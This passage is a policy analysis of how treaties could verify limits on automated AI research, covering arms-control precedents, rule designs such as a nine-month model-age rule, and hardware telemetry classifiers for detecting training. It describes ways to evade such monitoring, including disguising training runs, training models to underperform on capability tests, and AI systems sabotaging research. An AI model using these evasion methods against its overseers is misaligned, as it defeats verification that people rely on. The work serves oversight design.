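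Negotiations on a legally binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention began in 1995. The chairman's 2001 draft would have required members to declare facilities such as biodefense programs and high-security laboratories. It also provided for visits to randomly selected declared facilities, and for investigations when one member accused another of a violation. In July 2001 Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, rejected the draft and said that no amendment could make it acceptable.

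The American objections were partly technical. Peaceful biological research and weapons work use the same equipment, a weapons program can fit into a small building, and there are too many legitimate laboratories for inspectors to visit more than a few. The US government therefore expected the protocol to miss violators while exposing the secrets of its biodefense program and its drug companies. It also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls on dangerous materials.

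The European Union and many other participants wanted to continue the talks. They thought that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and give members a forum for raising doubts, though they did not claim that the protocol could prove compliance. The supporters were also divided. Russia wanted lists of agents and quantity thresholds, which others feared would create loopholes, while Iran and several developing countries wanted looser export controls, which Western states refused. The talks might have failed even without the American decision, and they never resumed. The members set up a working group in 2022 with verification on its agenda, but the convention still has no verification system.

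In September 2001, a few weeks after the American rejection, the *New York Times* revealed some of the biodefense work that inspectors might have found. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small plant in Nevada from commercial equipment to find out whether a terrorist could make germs that way. Another project planned to produce a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials said all of it was defensive. That may well be true, but an American inspector who found the same projects in a rival country would have had little reason to accept that explanation.

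### Chemical weapons: quantities and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. But the convention also set numerical thresholds and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out routine inspections.

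The Chemical Weapons Convention sets its strictest limits on Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents and have few peaceful uses. A member may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and the rules for each laboratory depend on how much it makes.

| Where the chemicals are made | Limit | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per country | The national total of one tonne, in reaction vessels of no more than 100 liters each | Declaration and regular inspection |
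| Other approved research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | 10 kilograms a year each | Declaration and inspection |
| Research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratories | Less than 100 grams a year each | No declaration or inspection |

The exemption in the last row lets ordinary chemistry continue without paperwork. The drafters could accept the risk of small-scale research because laboratory quantities are far too small for military use. A hundred grams of nerve agent is enough for several murders, but an army would need tonnes, and production on that scale leaves more evidence.

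Numerical limits on listed chemicals also miss any chemical that isn't on the list. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret and that Schedule 1 did not yet include. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denied responsibility. The convention's general ban still covered the poison because of its purpose, but the routine declarations and inspections did not. Members added the Novichoks to the schedule in 2019.

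Under the convention, members can request challenge inspections, the short-notice inspections mentioned earlier, when routine inspections can't resolve a suspicion. The requesting member names a site, and three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if they consider the request frivolous or abusive. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and may then take up to 108 hours to let it into the site. Scher notes that inspectors also have an explicit right to interview staff.

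The convention also provides for managed access, which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. These concessions are sensible when inspectors are looking for nerve agent, because a chemical sample can reveal it even with the computers logged off. Inspectors looking for AI research, however, would need to know what the computers were doing.

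No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has yet demanded a challenge inspection, probably for political reasons. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence to justify the request, will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and may face a retaliatory request. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the poison but did not ask for an inspection in Russia. The United States has also weakened the rule that members can't refuse a challenge inspection. Its 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the treaty does not contain. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but the procedure is untested in a real dispute.

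### Research controls imposed on Germany and Iraq

The victors in a war can demand access that a country negotiating as an equal would refuse. If limits on research fail even then, a lack of legal powers is unlikely to be the reason.

In April 1946 the Allied Control Council, through which the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union governed occupied Germany, issued Law No. 25 on scientific research. It banned mainly military research and applied research in listed fields, including nuclear physics, aerodynamics and rocket propulsion. Work in some other fields required permission. Research institutes had to obtain authorization, report on their activities and admit inspectors. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues similarly separates research to ban from research to monitor.

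The controls seem to have worked best where research needed large and unusual equipment. West Germany built no nuclear reactor until the restrictions ended in 1955. But the occupying powers also wanted German expertise. The United States recruited about 1,600 German specialists after the war. The Soviet Union, one of the governments responsible for enforcing the ban, directed German engineers in its zone as they continued forbidden research on rockets and jet engines. In October 1946 it moved more than 2,000 specialists to its own territory in a single operation.

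Iraq faced far more intrusive inspections after its defeat in 1991. UN Security Council Resolution 687 required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the facilities used to research and develop them. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN Special Commission could go anywhere without notice, question scientists, copy documents and install cameras. In September 1991 a team found papers on nuclear weapon design in Baghdad. When the team refused to hand them back, Iraqi forces held it in a parking lot for four days.

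The biological program took longer to uncover. In August 1991 Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had done only defensive research, and for almost four years they continued to deny having made weapons. The inspectors could not disprove a claim about intentions, but they undermined Iraq's account by tracing purchases. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and could not account for roughly 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but it did not admit putting them into weapons until after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the programs, defected the following month.

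After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991. It also learned that the Iraqi intelligence service had run undeclared laboratories from 1991 to 2003, where it tested poisons, mainly for its own operations. About seven years of highly intrusive inspections had apparently not exposed these laboratories. The inspections had ended the large programs, but inspectors could not prove to a suspicious American government that nothing remained.

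### Which limits inspectors could check

Sorted by what each limit depended on, the cases show a fairly consistent pattern.

| Basis of the limit | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A visible step | Field tests of missile defenses; prototypes of new Iranian centrifuges | Gave both sides a usable line, though lawyers disputed which technologies it covered |
| A place | Soviet early-warning radar; uranium tests at Natanz | Satellites or inspectors could see whether the activity was in the right place |
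| A quantity | Iranian test centrifuges; Schedule 1 chemicals; Iraqi bacterial nutrients | Inspectors could count, but small amounts and unlisted substances escaped |
| A purpose | Biological weapons; Section T | Evidence came years late, mostly from defectors, documents or foreign intelligence |

A handful of cases can't show that the choice of limit caused the outcome. States may accept checkable limits mainly on activities they don't badly want to pursue. The Soviet military valued its biological program enough to hide it for years, and it might also have hidden a production plant under a treaty with strict quantity limits. Checkable limits also do little to keep an agreement in force. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and from the Iran deal in 2018, and difficulty verifying the research limits wasn't the main reason in either case.

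Still, the kind of limit matters to negotiators, because disputes over a step, a place or a number were at least about facts that both parties could observe. Limits on purpose led to disputes about intentions, and most of the evidence came from people who had been inside the program. Such limits may be necessary anyway, because a list or a threshold can't anticipate every invention. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general ban defined by purpose with specific limits that inspectors can check, and it is probably the best model for AI among these treaties.

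### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The older treaties could leave laboratory research alone because a successful experiment was still far from a usable weapon. A nationwide missile defense required years of visible construction, and a chemical arsenal required tonnes of material. An AI developer that finds a better training method can apply it at once on chips it already has, without moving a prototype out of the laboratory or visibly changing the building.

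The equipment used in AI research is also less revealing. AI chips have many legitimate uses, whereas Schedule 1 chemicals have few and a new model of centrifuge is distinctive. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, partly because its only conspicuous inputs are data centers and chips.

AI research also differs in how quickly it can be done. Under the chemical convention's timetable, a laboratory could start the four-day experiment on eight chips described earlier when the inspectors landed, then finish it and delete the files before it had to let the inspectors in.

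Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the limits of precedent in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think AI agreements resembling older ones, such as deals to share technology, would be about as verifiable as their predecessors. Rules about what a computer may calculate are a new kind of problem, because states can't reliably learn from a distance what computations another state is running. But Harack and colleagues expect that, if states cooperate, about five years of serious work on monitoring hardware could make rules on AI development in data centers verifiable, even if developers learned to spread large training runs over many small sites.

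If they are right, AI has one advantage over most of the older cases, because a computer, unlike a flask of bacteria, can record in great detail what was done with it. Section T did not give the IAEA the right to put monitoring equipment on Iranian computers, but an AI agreement could include that right for every declared data center. For computers that a state has not declared, inspectors would be in much the same position as Amano in 2017.

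## Defining automated AI research so that inspectors can check it

The wording of a research ban strongly affects how hard it is to verify. If a treaty banned all new AI training, inspectors would only have to distinguish training from inference. Most realistic definitions would allow some experiments and forbid others, and Scher expects such bans to be much harder to enforce by monitoring what chips do.

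There has been little public debate about how to define automated AI research so that inspectors can check it. The July 2026 open letter called for tools to "pace" automated AI development. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, objected that "pace" is vague and could cover many different policies. IFP wants governments to specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and to set thresholds for them.

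### A ban by purpose

Article VIII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans research that "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. The banned research includes work on better methods for training general-purpose systems and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, remains legal if it does not advance general capabilities.

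Like the older bans defined by purpose, this one can cover new inventions, but inspectors would have to predict what research will lead to and decide how large an improvement is prohibited. The article covers training methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to develop a general-purpose system. Suppose a developer finds ten improvements that each make training 10% more efficient. No single improvement is dramatic, but together they make training about 2.6 times as efficient.

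The drafters expected arguments about this, so they propose a Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, to draw the line between monitored and banned research. Researchers could ask it for rulings, and it could move the line as the technology changed. They model it on the American agency that decides what counts as a nuclear secret. The division would make the rule clearer over time, but two rival governments would have to agree on its rulings.

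### Rules about the AI systems

Article VIII applies equally to human and automated research. A treaty aimed at automation could instead restrict what AI systems do in research, or which systems may do it. IFP suggests that official guidelines should specify how much human oversight automated research needs. The guidelines could require human approval for training runs or limit how long agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) work alone. Scher discusses lists of permitted models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes limiting the capability or the age of models used in AI research.

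| Rule | What it forbids | What inspectors would check | Lawful work it catches | How to obey only the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by purpose | Research that advances frontier capabilities | Plans, code, results and researchers' explanations | Efficiency work and much safety research | Describe the work as product engineering |
| Human approval | AI systems starting training runs on their own | Approval records, compared with actual runs | Routine retraining, such as nightly updates to a spam filter | Have one person approve hundreds of runs unread |
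| Time limit | Agents working more than, say, four hours without human review | Session and review records | Long jobs for customers, such as converting old software | End each session on time and pass its notes to a new agent |
| Permitted models | Running any model that is not on the list | Fingerprints of the weights in use | New or customized models that have nothing to do with AI research | Give a permitted model better tools, or run many more copies |
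| Capability ceiling | Using models above a set test score for AI research | Test results, and what each model works on | Safety research that needs a strong model | Train the model to do badly on the test |
| Nine-month rule | Using models less than nine months old for AI research | Training dates, and what each model works on | Safety research on the newest models | Keep improving an old model without changing its official date |

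Human approval and time limits are easy to record but hard to make meaningful. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. If each had to stop for review every four hours, people would have to do 180,000 reviews a day. At five minutes each, that would take nearly 1,900 people working eight-hour shifts. The company would have to run far fewer agents or let the reviews become a formality. Inspectors could easily confirm that someone clicked "approve", but not whether she understood what she was approving. A time limit also becomes looser as agents get faster, because they can do more work in the same number of hours.

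A big advantage of a list of permitted models is that inspectors don't need to know what a model is being used for. Running any unlisted model on a declared chip is a violation. A list could instead name the forbidden models and permit all others, but this would be easy to evade if it relied on fingerprints, because changing a single weight produces a new fingerprint. Scher favors permitting only listed models because it is hard to show that an unfamiliar model can't do restricted research.

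The strict version also has drawbacks. Many businesses adapt a model to their own data, which changes its weights, so each adapted copy would need approval. Someone would also have to decide which models are weak enough to permit. Developers could filter the training data, train a model to refuse research tasks, or try to remove its research skills afterwards, but Scher says none of these methods is robust yet. Those skills overlap with ordinary programming, so a list strict enough to prevent automated research might also exclude the coding assistants that most software companies now use.

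A capability ceiling has the same measurement problem. Scher describes a possible rule that would limit code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research. But he adds that testers can't currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about detecting deliberate underperformance. It thinks auditors could probably do so by giving the model extra training on research tasks and by searching the developer's work for signs that it had trained the model to fail. These checks might catch a dishonest developer, but they wouldn't show what an honestly tested model could do a year later with better tools.

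### The nine-month rule

The AI Futures Project suggests restricting models by age, which avoids having to measure their capability. Companies could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a company finished a model on 1 January, it could sell it to customers the next day, but its researchers would have to use older models for AI research until October.

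The rule's effect grows with the speed of progress. At today's pace, the models doing research would be nine months of progress behind the newest ones. If progress became four times faster, the same nine-month delay would put them three years behind, measured at today's pace. The rule also slows the feedback loop that worries its supporters, in which each model helps build a better one, because each cycle would take at least nine months.

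The AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model to compare the nine-month rule with a requirement that companies devote most of their computing power to customers and published safety research. In the model, the nine-month rule allowed faster progress at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. The group thinks delay is most valuable at the higher levels, where the risks are greater and AI systems can contribute more to safety work. The result depends on the group's assumptions about how quickly automated research would accelerate. The group spent only about a week on its proposals, calls them tentative, and says it has studied this one less thoroughly than its main recommendations.

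Other arguments also support the rule. It delays when an AI system becomes capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor's goals to match its own. The public would probably get access to new models before developers used them for research, which would give society more time to react. People who doubt that automation will speed up progress much would lose little by accepting the rule, because it will make little difference if they are right.

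For inspectors, a date is much better than a judgment about capability, although they would still have to establish which model is running. But the date can be ambiguous, because developers keep training models after release. If every update restarted the nine-month wait, a company that fixed a security flaw couldn't use the model for research during that time. If updates didn't count, the company could keep adding new abilities to a model that was officially old. Drafters could restart the wait only when an update used more than, say, 1% of the original training computation, but some useful improvements need less than that.

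A more serious difficulty is that customers would have access to the newest models. A researcher could open an ordinary customer account and ask the model for help with a training method, or use a competitor's model. To prevent this, inspectors would have to look for AI research in external inference as well as inside the laboratories. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that auditors would need to examine a model's activity and decide whether it counted as AI research, but says this "seems doable with some iteration". That is more plausible when auditors work in the offices of a few American companies than when they must cover two rival states and all their companies' customers.

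The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Without the exemption for testing, a developer couldn't find out how good a new model was at AI research, because the test requires the model to do AI research.

The nine-month rule would slow automated research without stopping it, because newer models would keep becoming eligible. Governments that wanted a halt, as Scher and colleagues do, would need a fixed ceiling or a closed list. The AI Futures Project mentions a fixed ceiling as an alternative but thinks a single country could adopt only a fairly high one.

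### A hard case: faster inference code

Suppose a company asks an agent to rewrite the code that runs its model, and the new version produces the same outputs with half the computation. Customers pay less, but the company's research agents run on the same code, so the company can also run twice as many of them on the same chips. Experiments that need many model outputs also require less computation.

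Lawyers could argue either way about whether the ban by purpose covers faster inference. Article VIII covers training methods, and a method for speeding up inference is not obviously one. But developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the successful attempts, so faster inference also reduces the computation needed for training. Scher and colleagues write in their own commentary that the ban would need to cover advances in inference algorithms. Inspectors would learn little by asking about the company's motives, because it could truthfully say that it wanted to cut its customers' bills.

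Requiring human approval of training runs would not affect the project, since the agent never starts one. A time limit would only make the agent pause for review. Neither rule would prevent the acceleration, but inspectors could certify that the company had complied with both.

Under a permitted-models rule, the answer is clear, because the agent's work is legal if its model is on the list. But that answer may be wrong if the list was not chosen carefully, since a model that can halve the cost of inference can probably help with other research too.

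The capability ceiling and the nine-month rule both depend on whether writing inference code counts as AI research. If it does, the company must use a weaker or older model, which may take longer or find a smaller improvement. Otherwise, the company can use its best model, so it has a reason to classify as much work as possible as customer service. Inspectors here face much the same question as they would under the ban by purpose, although these two rules look more objective.

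Drafters could avoid that question by regulating where the new code runs. The company could use it for customers immediately but would have to keep the old version on research chips for a fixed period. Inspectors could then compare software versions instead of investigating motives. The company would have to maintain two versions, and its engineers might still apply the lessons elsewhere, but both sides could at least check compliance with the rule.

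### Safety research and the publication requirement

Most supporters of a ban want safety research to continue, and some of it needs capable AI systems. But much safety research also makes AI more useful. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, began partly as safety research and helped turn language models into commercial products. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and doubts that a regulator who knows less than the company could separate the two.

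A simple treaty exemption for safety work would therefore give every developer a reason to classify more of its research as safety work than it does now. Mint reports that, by Anthropic's own count, about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety work.

The AI Futures Project proposes a publication requirement instead. Companies would set aside part of their computing power for safety research and publish the results of everything they did with it. They would also publish the code, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more, but the auditors would see the full records and make sure the company published any gains in capability. The share would start at perhaps 5%, to limit the harm if companies used it all for capabilities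 research, and could rise to 25% if the arrangement worked.

The requirement to publish discourages companies from using this computing power to find better training methods, because a company would pay the whole cost and then hand the method to its competitors. Inspectors could check only whether the company had published a project, instead of judging whether it was really about safety. An agreement could combine this requirement with the nine-month rule by banning safety research on all other computing power, so that companies could not use safety research as an excuse there.

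But the requirement could also make safety research less useful. If companies have to publish everything, they may keep their best models and methods out of that research, and researchers may then learn little about the systems that matter most.

Between states, the incentive is also less reliable. A government might be willing to pay for a discovery even if its rival got a copy. Publication would also give new methods to hidden projects and to countries outside the treaty, so Scher's catalogue includes a review of sensitive research before publication. The AI Futures Project nonetheless recommended publishing all AI research under an international deal, partly because openness makes verification easier. That is reasonable if the aim is to slow everyone down together and governments control most of the world's chips, but publishing better training methods seems reckless if the aim is a halt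 and many chips are unaccounted for.

### Could a graded scale set the limit?

A treaty might limit the overall degree of automation, which would avoid the need to define each activity. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that could serve as a template. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI system collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

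Suppose a treaty limited the share of AI-led work to 10%. An engineer who asks Claude to find out why a training run is failing and fix it has probably assigned an AL4 task. If she splits the job into five instructions and sends them one at a time, the same work may count as AL3. The research would be almost as fast, and the company would stay under the limit. Counting AL3 work toward the limit would not help, because AI already collaborates on or leads more than 90% of Anthropic's research.

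The measurement is also too weak for a treaty. Anthropic based its figures on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. This is acceptable for a voluntary report, but a rival government would not accept a finding of compliance from the inspected company's own product. The share also rose so fast that a company inspected every six months could have gone from well below a 10% limit to more than twice that between visits.

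Independent raters would help, but they might still disagree. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data when it examined the company's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what it showed. The public can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

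Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's central estimate as roughly double the rate of progress from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times that rate. If a treaty prohibited anything faster than a doubling, this evidence would be consistent with both compliance and a serious violation. METR also had the company's cooperation, which foreign inspectors might not get.

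A graded scale would work better as a trigger. IFP proposes "if-then" commitments, in which a certain level of capability or risk triggers an agreed response. A treaty could require more frequent inspections or a meeting of the parties once the share of AI-led work passed 10%. A wrong measurement would then waste some time and money but would not amount to an accusation of cheating.

### Registering research plans in advance

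Any rule negotiators choose will leave borderline cases, and it is better to settle them before the work starts. Scher proposes that high-risk organizations register their plans with the verification body, which would screen them for restricted research. The company with the faster inference code could describe the change it wanted, which model would do the work and where the new code would run. The verification body could approve the project, reject it, or approve it for customers only.

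Registration mainly prevents accidental violations, but it also makes deliberate ones harder to excuse. If inspectors find restricted research in a registered project, the reviewers made a mistake. A company found doing it outside any registered project has broken the registration rule, and nobody has to prove what it intended.

Reviewing experiments before they run would delay them. Scher's precedents, ethics boards for research on people and official review of drug trials, are both slow. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug in people normally has to wait 30 days, during which the regulator can object. With the same wait, a four-day AI experiment would take 34 days. Scher expects automated screening to be much faster, and it would have to be if thousands of agents were proposing experiments. But each side would then have to trust the screening system, and developers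 would soon learn which descriptions of experiments it approved.

Researchers also change their plans after almost every result, so they would spend much of their time filing amendments if each registration covered a single experiment. But they could hide nearly anything under a registration for a whole program, such as "improving the efficiency of our models". A reasonable compromise would be to register programs with limits on computation, models and methods, and require a new filing only when a project exceeds those limits.

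Secrecy may be a harder problem. An AI company's research plans are among its most valuable assets, and under a US–China agreement the reviewers might include people from the rival country. Automated screening could keep most plans away from human readers, but officials would still need to see the disputed ones, which are likely to be the most interesting.

Finally, reviewers can't approve an unexpected discovery in advance. An agent working on a permitted medical project might find a much better general method for training models. Scher and colleagues propose that each government set up a secure system for reporting and containing such accidents. A company that used this system would have followed the rules, but its researchers would still know the method.

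## Telling automated research from ordinary inference in a declared data center

The declared data center in the earlier example had 10,000 chips, 9,000 of which supposedly served customers. To check that claim, inspectors have to rule out training on those 9,000 chips and then establish that the inference on them isn't helping to develop better AI. Hardware sensors can do a lot to rule out training, but they are almost useless for determining what inference is for. To find that out, inspectors have to examine what the AI systems read and write.

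### What training looks like from outside

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a chip is running. The least intrusive method uses telemetry, which includes measurements such as power draw and network traffic but not the content of the computation.

Training repeats three operations. The model processes some data (the forward pass), the chip calculates how each weight should change (the backward pass), and the chip then changes the weights (the optimizer update). Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. The optimizer update mostly moves data in and out of memory, and the chip's power draw dips briefly during it. Training also uses more memory, because the chip has to store the calculated changes as well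 as the weights.

When many chips train one model together, they must combine their results, usually after every step. Power draw across the cluster therefore rises during calculation and falls during communication, about once a second. Chips that serve customers exchange much less data between racks, and their power draw doesn't rise and fall together because requests arrive and finish at different times.

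### How well classifiers detect training

Computer scientists first used telemetry this way to run supercomputers more efficiently. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published records of 3,430 labelled jobs. Their best classifier used about 60 seconds of chip readings to identify which of 26 types of neural network a job involved, and was 93% accurate. But every job was a training job, so the challenge did not test whether a classifier could tell training from inference.

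In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell training from other work using standard chip readings. They recorded nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

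They also disguised about half of the training runs. They invented 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. They then tested it on each family with that family left out of its training data. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that was spread over several chips. It did worst against disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier, detecting only 43% to 87% of them. After training on examples of a disguise, it caught every run that used it, so a cheater would gain most from a disguise that inspectors had never seen.

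These results hold only if the readings are not falsified, and the data center's owner controls the software that produces them. The classifier also mistook about 3% of other work for training. If that rate held in the example, the classifier would wrongly flag about 275 of the 9,000 chips at any moment. Inspectors could raise the threshold for an alarm, but they would then miss more real training.

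Readings from an inspector's own sensor, clamped to a chip's power cable, are harder to fake than reports from the owner's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used such a sensor to make 930 five-second recordings of one H200, a successor to the H100, running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The classifier detected training at least 99% of the time under three disguises it had not been trained on, and 48% to 88% of the time under the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power during the optimizer update raised the last figure to at least 98%, although they designed the rule with this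 disguise in mind.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on declared work, so that it flagged anything else. This suits a treaty that makes owners declare every type of job, because inspectors don't have to anticipate every disguise. In a day of recordings, the detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

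The chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours, which makes that false-alarm rate less impressive. Kimpson also used a single chip and a very small model, whereas a real data center would run many models under changing loads, and inspectors would have to record all of them. Someone could also corrupt the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to the half hour of recordings completely hid one of the disguised runs. The detector raised no extra alarms on declared work, so inspectors would have had no sign that it had stopped working. They would need to run some training themselves from time to time and check that the detector flagged it.

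A cheaper option is one power meter for the whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and searched its readings for the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. They detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise they tested hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but they still detected at least 87% of disguised runs when they observed for a full day. In small-scale tests, this disguise required roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result.

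The method is promising for large training runs but does little to detect research experiments. In the simulation, one big job used 90% of the computing power, and several small training runs ran in the background whether or not the data center was cheating. Kimpson and colleagues treated those small runs as noise, but restricted research could easily be among them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) also reports that power readings alone can't rule out hidden work as large as a machine's whole declared capacity, though inspectors can set a much tighter limit if they can re-run the declared work.

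### The problem of reinforcement learning

None of these experiments included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to reward success. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning usually goes into generating the attempts, which is inference.

If the same chips also update the weights, a detector might still recognize the updates, as it did when the researchers mixed training with inference. But a developer could update the weights elsewhere. The chips that produce the attempts would then run only inference, and even a perfect classifier would classify their work as inference.

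### Making a cluster fit only for inference

Inspectors could try to make training impractical instead of trying to detect it. Article VII of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let an international agency limit the chips' speed, their numerical precision, and the speed of the connections between them. If the agency still couldn't rule out prohibited work, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

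The most detailed estimates of what limits on bandwidth between racks would achieve come from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal essay based on about a week of work. The cables between racks in a modern cluster carry about 400 gigabytes a second, far more than serving text requires. The essay estimates from Google's traffic that a rack with the power of 100 H100s receives only about 20 kilobytes of text a second. Inspectors could therefore limit each rack to 100 kilobytes a second without disturbing text services, though image and video services would need more.

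At that speed, a rack would need about 28 hours to send 10 gigabytes of weight changes. Ordinary training needs at least thousands of these exchanges in sequence, and even a thousand would take more than three years.

But developers already know how to train with less communication. The essay estimates that they could exchange results at least a thousand times less often, and compress what they send about a hundredfold, without losing much performance. Reinforcement learning is even harder to stop. A developer with 5% of its chips in a secret data center could update the weights there and use the other 95%, in declared data centers, to generate attempts at training tasks. The essay suggests that training might continue almost as efficiently, because most attempts teach the model little and the developer would need to send back only the best ones.

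The essay therefore concludes that a bandwidth limit is not enough by itself. It proposes three stricter measures and estimates how strict each would have to be.

| Measure | What inspectors would do | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for computation or memory | Compare what the declared inference needs with what the chips can provide | More than 95% explained |
| Erasing memory | Make the chips overwrite everything they have stored, then reload the approved model | Every few minutes |
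| Re-running a sample of outputs | Check that the declared model really produced them | Less than 0.01% of output unexplained, against about 1% in current prototypes |

To check that a rack has erased its memory, inspectors could have the chips fill it with random-looking data generated from an agreed starting number, then request randomly chosen pieces of that data. Generating the data takes time, so a chip can return the pieces quickly only if it has stored them. The owner would then reload the approved model through a fast connection reserved for that purpose, while a hidden model of three gigabytes would take more than eight hours to reload through the slow connection. A hidden model can occupy a tiny fraction of a rack's memory, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.99% of it. Frequent erasure may also be impractical, according to the essay.

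According to the essay, any one of these measures would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible, and developers would need at least a year to find a way around it. A later note by the same author gives a more optimistic view of how quickly two of the measures, memory checks and the re-running of outputs, could be built. But the essay's predictions do not cover a period when AI systems are rapidly inventing new algorithms, which is what a limit on automated research is meant to prevent. The one-year estimate is therefore most useful if governments act early.

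These measures would also affect small experiments differently from large training runs. A bandwidth limit between racks wouldn't hinder an experiment on eight chips, because all eight fit in one rack. Frequent erasure would stop such an experiment from making progress if it had to run for several days. A model with 100 million weights takes up about 200 megabytes, and reloading it through the slow connection after each erasure would take over half an hour. Tests that finish in a minute or two could still run, and Barnett found that about a quarter of the innovations he studied needed little more than that.

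### Why telemetry can't identify research

Even a cluster that can only do inference is useful for automated research, because research agents spend much of their time reading, planning and writing code. Suppose one agent writes a training script while another, running on the same model, writes code for an online shop. The chips perform the same kinds of operation on the same weights to produce each word, so their power draw, memory use and network traffic are practically the same. A longer session uses more energy, but ordinary coding work can also require long sessions.

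To tell the two agents apart, inspectors need information about the session itself. The most direct evidence is what the agent reads and writes, but inspectors can learn a good deal without seeing it. The account shows whether the session belongs to a bakery or to the developer's research team. The list of connected tools shows whether the agent can start experiments, read their results or edit the code that trains the company's models. Records of how the output was used can show whether someone later ran the agent's code on a training cluster.

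Inspectors could start by checking which account each session belongs to and which tools it can use, because this information is less private than the text of a conversation. Most customer sessions have no connection to a developer's research systems, so inspectors could concentrate on sessions that can run experiments without human help. The other sessions could still contribute to research, because a person can copy code from one window to another.

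### Content classifiers inside the data center

Inspectors could examine the text without reading it themselves by using a content classifier, a program, usually an AI model, that sorts text into categories. It would run inside the data center and read the prompts, the agent's use of tools and the outputs. Only a verdict, such as "permitted" or "needs review", and a code number for the session would leave the building. If a session needed review, inspectors could first ask the company to explain it, then read the text only if the explanation was unsatisfactory.

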